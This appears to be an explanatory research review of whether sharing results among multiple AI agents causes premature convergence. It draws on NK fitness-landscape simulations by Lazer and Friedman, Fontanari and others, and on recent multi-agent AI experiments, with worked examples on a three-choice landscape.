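# Does information sharing make AI agents converge too early? The prediction from NK landscapes and the evidence

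## NK landscapes and what they predict about sharing

Companies and research groups now often have several AI agents work on the same problem and read each other's results. An agent here is a trained model that works on its own over many steps, writing code, running it, looking at the score and choosing what to try next. Sharing saves agents from having to rediscover what others have already found. But simulations of problem-solving groups, many of them older than today's language models, suggest that sharing can also lead to premature convergence. This happens when every agent drops its own line of work for the best one it can see, and the whole group ends up on one mediocre solution, or a few similar ones, while better solutions are still within reach.

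Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a case that looks like early convergence. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days on the open question of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Each copy worked in its own sandbox and posted findings to a shared forum and code to a shared store. The score was the fraction of a performance gap that a method closed, from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on correct answers). The agents reached 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached in seven days. Each agent in that run had a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored much lower, though still almost three times the human score.

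Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured the narrowing in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same experiment. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of method, then tracked the entropy of the agents' distribution across them. Entropy is zero when all agents work in one family and grows as they spread out. Without assigned directions, the agents soon clustered in a few families, such as self-training.

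The forum may not be why the agents converged on self-training. The team with directions had the forum too, and the nine agents were copies of one model, so they might have chosen self-training without reading each other's work. To separate these causes, we need some idea of what sharing alone does to agents that start out different. Most of the theory on this comes from NK landscapes, a family of artificial problems.

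### The NK model

The NK model came from evolutionary biology. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) treated evolution as an uphill walk on a landscape whose height represents fitness, and applied this idea to how antibodies mature. Organisation researchers later adopted the model because two whole numbers, N and K, are enough to set a problem's size and difficulty.

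A solution is a row of N yes-or-no choices, written as a string of 0s and 1s, so there are 2^N possible solutions. Each choice makes a contribution to the score. The contribution of choice i depends on choice i itself and on K other choices, where K can be anything from 0 to N − 1. For every combination of those K + 1 choices a computer draws a random number, usually between 0 and 1, and from then on the numbers stay fixed. The score of a whole solution, its fitness F, is the mean of the N contributions:

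F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

*Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (Fontanari and Rodrigues, 2015) gives an example with N = 4 and K = 2, where each choice's partners are the next two choices in a ring. For the string 0110, the four contributions are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so F, their average, is 0.275. Changing only the first choice gives 1110 and replaces three of the four contributions with new random numbers, because the first contribution depends on that choice and the third and fourth have it as a partner. Only the second contribution, 0.2, stays the same.

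A string is a peak, or local optimum, if no single change improves it. The highest peak is the global optimum. A landscape's ruggedness is the number of peaks it has, which depends mostly on K.

When K = 0, each choice has a better setting that doesn't depend on the other choices. The landscape therefore has a single peak, the best string, and a searcher who sets each choice to its better setting, one at a time and in any order, will reach it.

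At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every contribution depends on the entire string. Changing one choice redraws all N contributions, so a string's score carries no information about its neighbours' scores. A string has N neighbours, one for each choice that could change. The string and its neighbours have N + 1 independent scores from the same distribution, each equally likely to be the highest, so the string is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). Adding up the probabilities for all 2^N strings gives an expected 2^N/(N + 1) peaks. (Two neighbours can't both be peaks, but expectations add even when events are not independent.) For N = 20 that is about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million strings. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) notes that the number grows exponentially with N.

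For K between 0 and N − 1, the peaks have to be counted. Reia, Herrmann and Fontanari (2016), in *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes*, generated 100 landscapes with N = 16 at each of three settings and found an average of 84 peaks at K = 3 and 665 at K = 7. By comparison, there is a single peak at K = 0, and the formula gives 3,855 for K = 15. The count varies considerably between individual landscapes, and at K = 3 it ranged from 43 to 132.

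Ruggedness can also be described by the correlation between the scores of neighbouring strings, which differ in one choice. Changing a choice redraws an average of K + 1 contributions, its own and those of the K choices that, on average, have it as a partner. This leaves an average of N − K − 1 contributions unchanged. All contributions have the same variance, and the redrawn ones are independent of the old, so the correlation equals the average share left unchanged, (N − K − 1)/N, or 1 − (K + 1)/N. For N = 20 and K = 5, it is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70.

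Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, give a general formula for the correlation between the fitness of strings that differ in d choices. It is the number of ways to pick d choices out of N − K − 1, divided by the number of ways to pick d out of N. With N = 20 and K = 5, the correlation falls from 0.70 at one change to 0.48 at two and 0.13 at five. The formula holds however the K partners are picked, but the number of peaks depends on how they are picked, so climbers can get stuck more often on one landscape than on another with identical correlations.

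Sharing a high score can help others search because, on a smooth landscape, a better string is on average closer to the best one. On a rugged landscape, Reia and colleagues explain, the shared information is often misleading, since it may lead others to a local optimum. A local optimum can still score well above a random string. On one landscape with N = 16 and K = 5, *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) counts 296 peaks. The 295 lower ones average 0.81 of the global optimum's score, against 0.60 for all strings. A group on a typical lower peak has therefore closed about half the gap in score between a random string and the global optimum, which is roughly what "mediocre" means here.

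### A landscape with three choices

A landscape with N = 3 and K = 2 is small enough to check by hand. Each contribution depends on all three choices, so no two strings have a contribution in common, and one may give the eight strings any totals between 0 and 1. (For a total of 0.50, set all three contributions to 0.50.) Take these:

| String | F | Its neighbours | Peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.50 | 100 (0.60), 010 (0.45), 001 (0.40) | no |
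| 001 | 0.40 | 101 (0.55), 011 (0.90), 000 (0.50) | no |
| 010 | 0.45 | 110 (0.70), 000 (0.50), 011 (0.90) | no |
| 100 | 0.60 | 000 (0.50), 110 (0.70), 101 (0.55) | no |
| 011 | 0.90 | 111 (0.35), 001 (0.40), 010 (0.45) | yes |
| 101 | 0.55 | 001 (0.40), 111 (0.35), 100 (0.60) | no |
| 110 | 0.70 | 010 (0.45), 100 (0.60), 111 (0.35) | yes |
| 111 | 0.35 | 011 (0.90), 101 (0.55), 110 (0.70) | no |

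Only 011 and 110 score higher than all their neighbours, so the landscape has two peaks, which matches the number the formula predicts on average, 2³/4 = 2. The global optimum is 011. It differs from 110 in two choices, and changing either one first lowers the score, to 0.45 at 010 or 0.35 at 111. A searcher at 110 who accepts only single changes that raise the score will therefore stay there.

Suppose two agents are searching this landscape. Agent A is already at 110, which scores 0.70, and agent B is at 001, which scores 0.40. If B works alone, it tries one random change per round and keeps the change if its score goes up. All three possible changes improve its score, to 0.50, 0.55 or 0.90, so B averages 0.65 after one round. One time in three, B reaches the global optimum in that round. Otherwise, the only way up is through 100 to 110, and B ends there with A, at 0.70.

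Suppose instead that B copies its best peer, meaning it adopts the highest-scoring solution it can see if that solution beats its own. After one round B scores 0.70, more than the 0.65 it could expect alone. But now neither A nor B will ever find 011.

After that first round, the two agents' mean score is 0.70 with copying and 0.675 without. Their best score, that of the better agent, is 0.70 with copying and, on average, about 0.77 without. Copying raised the mean but lowered the best, so someone who looked only at the mean after one round would call it a success. With more rounds, the isolated pair also pulls ahead on the mean, at about 0.73.

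B gave up exploration (trying untested solutions) for exploitation (using the best solution already known). Any searcher has to divide its effort between the two. In a group, exploitation immediately benefits the agent that does it, while one agent's exploration may benefit everyone later. Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, found the same pattern in a simulation of larger networks, where faster spread of information on complex problems improved performance in the short run but lowered it in the long run.

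Agents can also commit too early when they have no solution to copy. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language-model agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the agents tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one. A standard statistical rule that gives extra weight to less-tried options mostly ended up with the better peer. Such weak exploration would narrow a group's search whether or not its members shared anything.

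### Two kinds of interdependence

K counts links between the choices inside one solution. In the example above, each agent holds a complete string of its own, and A's choices don't affect the value of B's string. In many teams, though, one agent writes the database code and another the interface, and the value of each part depends on the other.

Kauffman and Johnsen extended the NK model to this situation, with species in place of programmers. When a frog evolves a sticky tongue, the fly's fitness changes, and so do the adaptations that would help the fly. In their terms, a move by one species deforms the landscape of the other.

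The three-choice landscape shows how different the resulting trap is. Suppose the team has a single string, 110, which scores 0.70, and one agent controls the first choice while another controls the remaining two. The first agent can only move to 010, which scores 0.45. The second can reach 100, 101 and 111, all of which score below 0.70. Neither agent can improve the score alone, so the team stays 0.20 below the optimum even though no agent has copied another. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) starts from the same difficulty in teams of language-model agents, each of which owns one block of a shared solution. In one of its tests, robot routing, the robots of different agents can collide, so improving each block in isolation need not improve the whole. This is the problem represented in models of divided control, and it needs separate treatment because more communication might well solve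 it.

Real projects differ in how much their parts depend on each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and posted to a common forum. An agent that missed a flaw did not directly damage another's work. Other groups of agents had to build a computer game together, and its parts did depend on each other. Agents on two of the older models proposed many changes that conflicted and never made it into the common code. It would be odd to count all agreement in the game project as premature convergence, since agents whose code must fit together have to settle on some conventions, and it is often better to do so early.

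### What agents can share

In the simulations, an agent sees a string and its score. AI agents can share more kinds of information. Sharing a finished output, such as a program or a proof, is closest to copying a string. A shared plan fixes some choices and leaves the rest open. Notes may record scores or failed attempts, from which an agent can learn about the landscape without being given a position on it. Agents still in training can share experience, which consists of records of actions and outcomes that another agent learns from. They can also share policies, the rules by which a trained agent picks its next action. This is the deepest form of sharing, because agents with the same policy will tend to act alike even on problems that none of them has met.

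There is some evidence that sharing full solutions is risky. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) gave teams of agents 11 optimisation tasks with automatic scoring. When agents read each other's complete solutions, the average distance between their proposals fell from 0.315 to 0.229 within a single round. Compared with independent proposals, three methods that expose full solutions improved the results of teams running on one model by 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of mixed teams of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini by 0.02 to 0.08. This fits the NK model fairly well, because agents that start in the same place have little variety to lose. However, the differences are small and rest on five runs per condition, and the models are well behind current ones. Ann and colleagues suspect that sharing scores or reasons for failure would do less harm than sharing full solutions,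 but they did not test this.

### The prediction in four parts

For agents that each hold a complete solution, the claim about sharing breaks into parts that a study can check separately.

1. **Sharing speeds early gains.** In the first stretch of the search, scores rise faster in a group whose members see each other's solutions.
2. **Sharing reduces variety.** The group soon holds fewer distinct solutions, or solutions with a smaller average distance between them.
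3. **Sharing lowers the eventual result.** Given enough time, a group that shares less ends up with better solutions.
4. **The late loss appears only on rugged problems.** With a single peak, sharing costs nothing in the end.

A study can confirm some of these and leave the others open. Many studies measure only variety, which is not enough to establish premature convergence. On a landscape with K = 0, for example, variety falls to zero because every agent ends on the best string. Variety matters for the prediction because it can lead to better strings later, so the evidence has to include the quality of what the group finally finds. A study that ends early may cover only the fast start and conclude that sharing is good, which would be true on that time scale but might not hold over a longer run.

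Ruggedness also depends on what moves a searcher can make, and this is perhaps where the model fits AI agents least well. If an agent can change two choices at once, 110 is no longer a peak on the three-choice landscape, because the agent can move directly to 011, which is higher. For N = 20 and K = 19, each string then has 210 neighbours instead of 20, and the argument used earlier gives about 5,000 expected peaks instead of 50,000. A language-model agent can rewrite an entire program in one step, so in principle few local optima should trap it. Whether it does this or mostly makes small changes to what is already there depends on its behaviour, which can't be calculated from the landscape.

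### Why a test needs an isolated baseline

Agents can converge without any contact. *InferenceBench* (2026) had AI agents speed up the software that serves a language model to its users. In separate runs they overwhelmingly chose the same package, vLLM, and no run in the main condition delivered a solution built on an alternative that the instructions named. Without sharing anything, the agents agreed early and did worse than a simpler search with the same budget. In one of Anthropic's exercises, agents in several runs gave their first short story the same title, with no guidance on the subject.

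The remedy is an isolated baseline, in which the same agents work with the same total budget but can't see each other's work. If the isolated agents converge just as much, the similarity came from the base model (the trained model they all run on) or from the task. The effect of sharing is the difference in convergence between the sharing and isolated conditions.

A team that shares results should be compared with the same number of isolated agents, not with a single agent. Agent B, starting from 001 alone, finds the global optimum one time in three. If nine isolated agents start there and make independent random tries, at least one succeeds 97 percent of the time, since 1 − (2/3)⁹ ≈ 0.97. A team of nine that shared its results and succeeded in 70 percent of runs would therefore do much better than one agent but worse than nine isolated ones. This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent.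 If all nine agents run on one base model and make the same first change, they will succeed no more often than one agent, and running them in isolation will show that too.

Communication can use many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so the budget has to include them. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a self-organised group of four agents used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, because its members waited for one another and negotiated. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) held the number of tokens equal. Its agents built on skills their peers had worked out, but when they decided for themselves how much to learn from others, the population did no better than independent learners.

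The simulations can apply the same standard exactly. Fontanari and Rodrigues count every step by every agent toward the total search effort, and their baseline sets the probability of imitation to zero. With K = 0, imitation always beat independent search. On a landscape with K = 4 and 53 peaks, groups of fewer than ten agents did best when every agent could see all the others. Groups of 20 to 2,000 in which each agent watched more than 15 others could do far worse than agents working alone.

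## Simulations in which agents copy their best peer

### A run with three agents

The three-choice landscape shows how a group can miss a solution that one of its members was about to reach. Agent A starts at 100, which scores 0.60, agent B at 001 (0.40) and agent C at 000 (0.50). All three act at once in each round. An agent that sees higher-scoring peers copies the best of them. Otherwise it tests all three single changes to its own string and makes the best one, if that raises its score. The table lists the strings of A, B and C, in that order.

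| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All see each other | 100, 001, 000 | 110, 100, 100 | 110, 110, 110 | 110, 110, 110 |
| Each works alone | 100, 001, 000 | 110, 011, 100 | 110, 011, 110 | 110, 011, 110 |
| Alone for two rounds, then sharing | 100, 001, 000 | 110, 011, 100 | 110, 011, 110 | 011, 011, 011 |

With full sharing, B gives up 001 in the first round because A's string scores higher. But 001 is only one change away from the global optimum, 011, and A's string is farther away. All three agents end at 110, with a score of 0.70. If each works alone, B reaches 011 (0.90) in one round while A and C climb to 110, so the best result is 0.90 and the mean is about 0.77. If the agents work alone for two rounds and then share, all three end at 0.90.

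A sparser network would not have helped B. Suppose the agents stand in a line and see only the agents next to them. Whatever the order, B has a neighbour with a higher score, copies it in round 1, and the group ends at 110. Delay does help in this run. In a much longer line, distance has the same effect, because a high score at one end takes many rounds to reach the other.

After one round, the mean is 0.63 with sharing and 0.73 without, so this run doesn't show the fast start that sharing is supposed to bring. An agent that can test every single change in one round learns little from its peers at first. Copying helps early when searching alone is slow, such as when an agent has twenty choices and can try only one change per round.

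### Lazer and Friedman's model

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulates 100 agents with random starting strings on landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5, and averages the results over 1,000 landscapes. In each round, an agent looks at the agents it is linked to, and if the best of them has a higher score than its own, it copies that agent's entire string. Otherwise, it changes one choice at random and keeps the change only if its score goes up.

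The main comparison was between a line, in which each agent sees only the one or two agents next to it, and a full network, in which every agent sees all the others. The average path length is about 34 in a line of 100 agents and 1 in the full network. Other simulations used random networks with different numbers of links and small-world networks, in which most links are local and a few reach far across the group.

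The full network had the higher mean score at first, but the line overtook it after about round 18 and stayed ahead. At round 16, the agents in the line still held roughly 13 different solutions.

The full network starts well and stops early because every agent ends round 1 with the same string. A random string's score is the mean of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of √(1/240), or about 0.065. The best of 100 such strings scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.66. When the other 99 agents copy it, the mean score rises from 0.50 to about 0.66.

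From then on, nearly all the agents hold the same string, and each tries one of its 20 single changes at random. The chance that nobody tries a particular change is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, so the group almost always finds the best change available, and everyone copies it in the following round. A hundred fully connected agents therefore behave much like a single agent that starts from a good string, checks all 20 changes each round, adopts the best one, and stops at the first peak it reaches.

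When agents are arranged in a line, a solution can spread by one link per round in each direction. After 16 rounds it has reached at most 33 of the 100 agents, and the rest are still climbing elsewhere. If one of them finds a higher peak, that solution also spreads along the line.

So the result favours slow sharing over fast sharing, but it doesn't favour isolation. A hundred isolated agents would each stay on whatever peak they reached, and their mean score would be that of an average peak even if one of them had found the global optimum. Lazer and Friedman measured the mean, and on that measure a group needs some sharing to benefit from its best member.

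The size of the gap also depends partly on how Lazer and Friedman scaled the scores. They divided each score by that of the global optimum and raised the result to the eighth power. This doesn't affect any agent's decisions, because the strings stay in the same order, but it stretches the differences near the top. A string with 95 percent of the optimum's original score counts as 0.66, and one with 90 percent counts as 0.43, so a solution that looks mediocre on this scale may have been fairly good on the original one.

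In the random and small-world networks, shorter paths also gave better results early and worse results late. At intermediate times, moderately connected groups did best, because the sparsest groups had not yet spread their good solutions and the densest had already stopped improving. The best network therefore depends on how many rounds the group has. On landscapes with K = 0, every network reaches the single peak, and denser networks reach it sooner.

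When agents looked at their neighbours less often, the group did worse in the short run and better in the long run. Lengthening the paths had much the same effect, as did having the three agents work alone for two rounds before sharing.

### Imperfect and reluctant copying

Errors in copying can also keep a group from converging too fast. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, again used 100 agents and N = 20, but with K = 10. When an agent copied a peer, it kept each of its own choices with a probability between 0 and 0.5, so it ended up with a mixture of its old string and its peer's. On these rugged landscapes, more of this noise led to higher final scores but later consensus.

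Noise changed which network was best. When copying was nearly exact, the line beat the full network, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. When copying was very noisy, the full network could beat the line, which often reached the 200-round limit before the group agreed or even found a good solution. The mixtures kept solutions varied, so the group no longer needed long paths to preserve variety and could benefit from fast spread. This seriously qualifies any claim that dense communication is harmful in itself. It also seems relevant to agents that read a colleague's solution and adopt only part of it.

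Moderate noise even made the search faster on landscapes with a single peak. Boroomand and Smaldino think a partial copy is sometimes a large step towards the optimum.

They also gave each agent its own threshold, and an agent copied a peer only if the peer's score exceeded its own by more than that threshold. This too raised final scores on rugged landscapes and slowed the group down. The three-agent run shows both effects. If all three agents have a threshold of 0.25, B ignores A's lead of 0.20 and reaches 011 in the first round. C copies B in the second. By then A is at 110, which scores only 0.20 lower, so A never switches.

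### How long until someone finds the optimum?

José Fontanari and colleagues instead asked how much work a group does before one of its members finds the global optimum. In *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (Fontanari, 2015), each agent has two possible moves. With probability p, it compares its string with that of the best agent in the group and copies one of the choices in which they differ. Otherwise, or if the two strings are identical, it changes one of its own choices at random, even if this lowers its score.

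In Fontanari's model the random changes never stop, so the group always reaches the global optimum eventually. Premature convergence only delays it, although *Predictability of the imitative learning trajectories* (2018) notes that the wait can be very long. In Lazer and Friedman's model, by contrast, an agent rejects every change that lowers its score, so a group that has gathered on a local optimum may stay there for good, as Reia and colleagues point out.

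Fontanari divided the group's total number of moves by the number of possible strings. With N = 12 there are 4,096 strings, and isolated agents (p = 0) needed about 1.12 times that many moves, or roughly 4,600, for any value of K. Ruggedness makes no difference to them because they move at random and never use their scores. This is a weak baseline, since going through the strings one by one, without repeats, would take about 2,050 moves on average.

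The weakness matters most on smooth landscapes. With K = 0, the best arrangement, a group of five agents that copied whenever they could (p = 1), cut the number of moves fiftyfold, to about 90. But a single agent that kept only improving changes, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, would need only about 30. If six of its twelve choices are wrong at the start, the expected number of tries is 12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or about 29. Much of the benefit of imitation in Fontanari's model comes from giving the group a preference for higher scores, which its members lack when they work alone. The failures on rugged landscapes are stronger evidence about imitation, because the groups there did worse than agents that ignored their scores.

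One such failure occurred on a landscape with K = 2 and only five peaks. Ten agents that copied almost all the time typically gathered at the second-highest peak and stayed there for a long time before suddenly jumping to the optimum. They differed from each other by less than one choice on average. When an agent made a random change, it was likely to undo that change the next time it copied. The optimum was three changes away, and agents rarely got that far before copying returned them to the peak.

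That peak scored 98 percent as much as the optimum. The group did badly by Fontanari's measure, the time taken to find the optimum, but for most practical purposes it had solved the problem. A group can take a long time to find the best solution while already sharing one that is almost as good, so we can't judge from search time how mediocre the shared solution is.

In simulations on a landscape with K = 4 and 53 peaks, groups of more than 12 agents never found the optimum when p was 0.8. Smaller groups with the same p did much better than isolated agents. In general, each amount of copying had a best group size, and every group size had some amount of copying that did at least as well as none. With p above 0.98 on this landscape, Fontanari and Rodrigues found that the best size was two agents. With very little copying, the best size approached the number of strings.

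Boroomand and Smaldino (2021) found in *Hard Work, Risk-Taking, and Diversity in a Model of Collective Problem Solving* that larger teams generally did better, which seems to conflict with this result. But they judged a team mainly by its final score and how soon it got there. Fontanari counted every move made by the group, so adding a tenth agent helps only if it saves the others more moves than it makes. Fontanari's measure is probably more relevant to someone who pays for each AI agent's computing time.

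A later version of the simulation, in *Awareness improves problem-solving performance* (Fontanari, 2017), averaged results over 100 landscapes for each setting, with 20 agents and N = 16. With K = 0, more copying was always better. With K = 1, the landscapes had only about eight peaks on average, but very frequent copying already greatly harmed performance. The best amount of copying hardly changed as K rose from 1 to 5, but it fell as the group grew from 10 to 80 agents. Reia and colleagues found that on much more rugged landscapes, with K = N − 1, it is best not to copy at all.

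The 2017 paper also compared landscapes of different sizes, all with a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring strings. Increasing N from 12 to 20 raised the average number of peaks from 13 to 633, yet agents could copy more on the larger landscapes before it did harm. The share of strings that were peaks had fallen from about 0.3 percent to 0.06 percent, and Fontanari concluded that this density matters more than the number of peaks. Agents therefore do not necessarily need to share less on a large problem with many local optima.

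### Who is connected to whom

Fontanari and Rodrigues also tried a star network, in which one central agent is linked to all the others, which have no other links. On their landscape with K = 4, the star worked surprisingly well for small groups but failed with more than about 30 agents. Once the central agent reached a local optimum, it quickly drew the others there. Fontanari and Rodrigues compare the central agent to a blackboard on which the others look for hints. It is perhaps the closest thing in these models to a shared record, although it displays only one solution at a time and a real record can hold many.

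The evidence that path length matters is weaker than Lazer and Friedman's results suggest. Fontanari and Rodrigues simulated 200 agents with 14 links each and shortened the paths between them by replacing some or all of the local links with random ones. This made no difference on the smooth landscape. On the rugged one, it mattered only when agents copied almost often enough for the search to fail anyway. At a copying probability of p = 0.58, groups with random links failed while groups with only local links succeeded.

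Reia and colleagues compared four networks of 16 agents in which every agent had three links. When K = 7, the network with the shortest average path, 2.2, did worst. (Mason and Watts, in an experiment with people, had found that networks with short paths did best.) The best network had an average path of 3.35 and slightly outperformed one with 3.87. It had fairly separate clusters joined through a central agent, and Reia and colleagues suspect that the clusters helped the group escape local optima. Slowing information down generally helps on rugged landscapes, but average path length isn't the only property of a network that matters.

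### Which assumptions the argument needs

Smaldino and colleagues (2024) reviewed these models and several other kinds in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*. They argue that anything that prolongs variety before a group reaches consensus will improve its final solution, though the group will take longer to reach it. The main exceptions they see are problems simple enough to solve by individual trial and error, and groups whose members have conflicting aims. Their claim is strong and rests on assumptions that may not hold for a given group of agents.

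A long horizon is necessary, but how long depends on the set-up. The crossover came at round 18 with 100 agents, N = 20, K = 5 and one try per round, and there is no reason to expect the same number in other set-ups. Agents that test more changes per round may reach the crossover much earlier, and in the three-agent run the isolated agents were ahead from the start.

The agents also have to differ at the start. If A, B and C all start at 100, they all move to 110 in the first round, with or without sharing. This fits Boroomand and Smaldino's 2021 model, in which teams with more varied members ended with higher scores. Agents that start out more alike lose less by copying, so they also gain less from being told to work separately.

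The fast start depends more on accurate scores than the main pattern does. Suppose the agents measure their scores with random errors as large as the spread of the true scores. The string that appears best out of 100 random ones then has a measured score of about 0.73, but its true score averages 0.61, compared with 0.66 when measurement is exact. Everyone copies a solution that is worse than it looks, and unless someone measures it again, its inflated score will make better solutions look inferior. Smaldino and colleagues report that sparse networks also had an advantage in models where the payoff of each option varies by chance, so the main pattern doesn't depend on perfect measurement.

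### Agents that can make large jumps

The argument also assumes that agents change one choice at a time, since changing two at once can lead straight from 110 to 011. If all three agents are at 110 and each changes two choices at random, the chance that at least one of them reaches 011 in a given round is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 percent, and the others then copy it. The group still converges on 110, but it usually leaves within a round or two.

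Agents take longer to escape a shared peak on larger landscapes. With N = 20, there are 190 ways to change two choices, 1,140 ways to change three and 15,504 ways to change five. If 100 agents share a peak and the only better string is three changes away, random three-choice jumps will find it in about 11 rounds on average. If it is five changes away, random five-choice jumps will take about 155 rounds. In practice there may be several better strings, which shortens the search.

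A long random jump also discards most of what the group has learned. With K = 5, the scores of strings five changes apart are only weakly related, so such a jump is not much better than picking a string at random. About one random string in a thousand scores above 0.70, and fewer than one in ten thousand score above 0.75, so random jumps help less when the group has settled on a higher peak.

In Boroomand and Smaldino's simulations, the ability to change several choices at once reduced the danger of early copying but did not remove it. In their 2021 model, agents that sometimes made such jumps reached substantially better solutions on rugged landscapes, as long as the jumps were moderate, but took longer. On simpler problems the jumps made performance worse. In their 2023 model, agents could change up to five random choices at a time. Such agents will always find the global optimum given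 unlimited time, but within the 200 rounds allowed, reluctance to copy still raised their final scores, and this benefit roughly added to the benefit from jumps.

All these jumps are random. An agent that knows something about the problem can choose which parts to change together, so it might leave a local optimum far more easily than the binomial coefficients suggest. But if its ideas for the next jump come from the solution it has just read, it may keep landing near that solution even though it could in principle jump anywhere.

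## Simulations with other ways of learning from peers

In all the models so far, agents learn from their peers by copying from the best one they can see. They could instead look for solutions on which several peers agree, for example, or ask a peer for advice about their own solution. Under some of these rules, well-connected networks do best even on rugged landscapes.

### Copying the most common solution

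In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) compared copying the best peer with a conformity rule. They simulated 100 agents with random starting strings on landscapes with N = 15 and K = 0 or K = 7. In each of 200 rounds, each agent looked at a random sample of three or nine of its contacts. It considered the highest-scoring solution in the sample under the best-peer rule and the most common one under the conformity rule. If all solutions were equally common, an agent using the conformity rule searched alone. With either rule, the agent switched only if the solution it considered beat its own. Otherwise it tried one change to its own solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's model.

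So conformity is milder here than the word suggests, because no agent ever gives up a better solution to fit in with the others.

With K = 7 and every agent in contact with every other, best-peer copying gave the highest mean score early on, but the whole group soon settled on one local optimum. Conformity with samples of three was slower, and the group kept several different solutions. It reached the highest final mean of all the rules, well above best-peer copying and also above agents that only searched alone. With K = 0, every rule led to the single peak, and best-peer copying got there first.

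The three-agent run shows how the conformity rule protects a discovery. A, B and C start at three different strings, so no agent sees a solution twice and all three search alone. As in isolation, B reaches 011 while A and C end at 110. B then sees 110 twice but keeps its own string, which scores higher. But A and C never adopt 011, because only one agent holds it.

In a larger group, a second agent may climb to 011 by itself, and then the solution can spread. Suppose 100 agents all see each other, each samples three peers, and some agents hold a peak that is higher than any other solution in the group. The table gives the average number of other agents that adopt it in the next round.

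| Agents that hold the best peak | New adopters, best-peer rule | New adopters, conformity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 44.1 | 25.4 |

Under the best-peer rule, a single discovery spreads through the group within a few rounds. Under conformity, it can't spread until a second agent has reached it independently, and even then a third agent adopts it only after about 16 rounds on average. In the meantime, the other agents keep improving different solutions.

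Such independent rediscoveries are common enough for the rule to work. On slightly larger landscapes, with N = 16 and K = 7, Reia and colleagues counted 665 peaks on average. If 100 agents climbed to those peaks independently, we would expect at least seven pairs of agents to share a peak.

Both rules gave better final results with samples of three than with samples of nine. Barkoczi and Galesic attribute this to small samples giving a noisy picture of the group, so that agents copy less at first and explore more. The arithmetic of the conformity rule supports this. If two agents hold the same string and all the other strings differ, a third agent is 12 times as likely to see both in a sample of nine as in a sample of three. Large samples also make it harder to replace a solution that has already spread. If 90 agents share one solution and 10 hold a better one, the better solution gains two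 or three adopters per round with samples of three, but only about one every 30 rounds with samples of nine.

Barkoczi and Galesic then ran both rules, with samples of three, on ten networks. One was the full network, and in the other nine each agent had 19 contacts. They correlated each network's final mean score with its diameter, the number of links between the two agents farthest apart. Under best-peer copying the correlation was 0.83, so groups did better when information spread slowly, as Lazer and Friedman had found. Under conformity the relationship reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. Some of the networks had the same diameter, so both correlations rest on few distinct diameters. Conformity beat best-peer copying on every network.

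Barkoczi and Galesic explain the reversal as a balance between the speed of the learning rule and the speed of the network. Best-peer copying spreads solutions so fast that a slow network helps by restraining it, while conformity spreads them so slowly that a fast network helps. The need for two discoverers probably contributes too. In the full network, any agent might sample two agents that have reached the same peak. When agents see only their 19 nearest neighbours, two agents on opposite sides of the network may hold the same excellent solution without any agent seeing both.

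These results concern only the mean score. Conformist agents had a higher mean than isolated agents, but the best of 100 isolated agents may still have found a better solution than the best conformist. Barkoczi and Galesic also raised the scores to the eighth power, as Lazer and Friedman had, which widens the margins.

### Asking a peer what it would try next

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) distinguished copying a peer's solution from asking the peer for ideas about one's own. In the main simulations, 16 agents searched a 100-by-100 grid in which each cell was a solution and the scores formed a surface with many peaks. Simulations on NK landscapes gave the same pattern of results. Each agent and cell was randomly assigned one of 100 skills. An agent could see the scores of the eight cells next to its own, and of any cell within a distance of six that matched its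 skill.

A copying agent moved to the cell of its best-scoring contact if that cell scored higher than every cell the agent could see for itself. A collaborating agent stayed where it was and looked at the nearby cells that matched its contacts' skills, in addition to those that matched its own. This is like showing a colleague a half-finished design and asking what they would change.

Collaboration lets an agent see more cells. An agent working alone can see about one of the roughly 104 cells that lie within a distance of six but not next to it. In a full network, a collaborating agent can see about 15 of them, because the sixteen agents have about 15 different skills between them. In a line, where it has at most two contacts, it can see about three. An agent gets stuck only when no cell it can see scores higher, so a collaborating agent gets stuck on fewer cells.

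On the rugged surface, copying made the group's best result worse than that of 16 isolated agents, and collaborating made it better. But copying raised the mean above that of the isolated agents, because everyone ended up with the best member's solution. In groups that only collaborated, good solutions did not spread, so the mean was lower than in groups that copied, and the worst-placed members fell far behind. A little copying closed most of that gap in the long run.

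The ranking of the networks depended on how often agents collaborated. The line beat the full network when agents only copied, but lost to it on both the best and the mean result when they only collaborated. Akçakır and colleagues also added random links to the line. More links lowered the mean result when agents only copied and raised it when they only collaborated.

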